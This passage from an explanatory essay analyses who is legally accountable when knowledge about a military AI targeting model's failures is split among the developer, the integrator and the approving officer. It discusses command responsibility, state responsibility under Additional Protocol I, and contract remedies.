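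A special rapporteur is an independent expert whose findings are not legally binding. Albanese gave few specifics about how soldiers used Palantir's tools, so her report is weak evidence that the company assisted a particular crime. It could still matter in a later case because, after July 2025, an executive at one of these companies would have trouble claiming ignorance of the allegations. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the allegations were true and that the executive knew it.

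### When each person knows only part

Critics of military AI argue that responsibility can disappear along the supply chain when the knowledge needed to prevent a harmful strike is split among several people. Suppose a developer knows from tests that its model misreads pictures taken at dusk, and the integrator knows that its screen leaves out the model's confidence score. The officer knows that a picture was taken at dusk but has heard about neither problem, and approves a strike that kills a family.

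The critics are largely right about criminal law. Courts do not usually combine several people's knowledge to establish one guilty mind. Even the verdict against Lafarge as a company rested on what its own officials did and knew. At Minab, knowledge was divided among several people, since the analyst's remarks about the site never reached the planners.

The usual reply is that the people who order attacks remain answerable. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. Geairon (2026), in *Deciding under algorithms*, argues that responsibility for using force rests with humans and cannot pass to a machine. An officer who does not know how reliable a tool is at dusk can ask, or get a second image. Commanders can also be guilty if they should have known that their troops were committing crimes and failed to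 act.

Command responsibility does not fill the whole accountability gap. Commanders are liable for their subordinates only if a subordinate committed a crime, so an honest mistake is not covered. A careless officer may face military discipline or dismissal but not a war crimes trial. The state, however, is responsible for the combined failures of all its officers, and a claim that it neglected feasible precautions does not require one person who knew everything. For example, an army that buys a targeting system could have asked both suppliers about its weaknesses.

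Proving any of this requires records. Geairon warns that opaque systems make it harder to trace afterwards how officers interpreted and weighed information. Contracts could reduce the problem by requiring the developer to report known failures directly to the army and the integrator to show the confidence score. The officer would then know this when deciding and could fairly be held responsible for ignoring it.

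If the commander, the integrator and the developer each knew only part of the facts, that is a much better excuse for the first strike than for the second. Once an investigation has connected the dusk pictures, the missing score and the family's deaths, all three can read its findings. A developer that then keeps supplying the model unchanged can no longer claim ignorance, though it may still have no criminal purpose.
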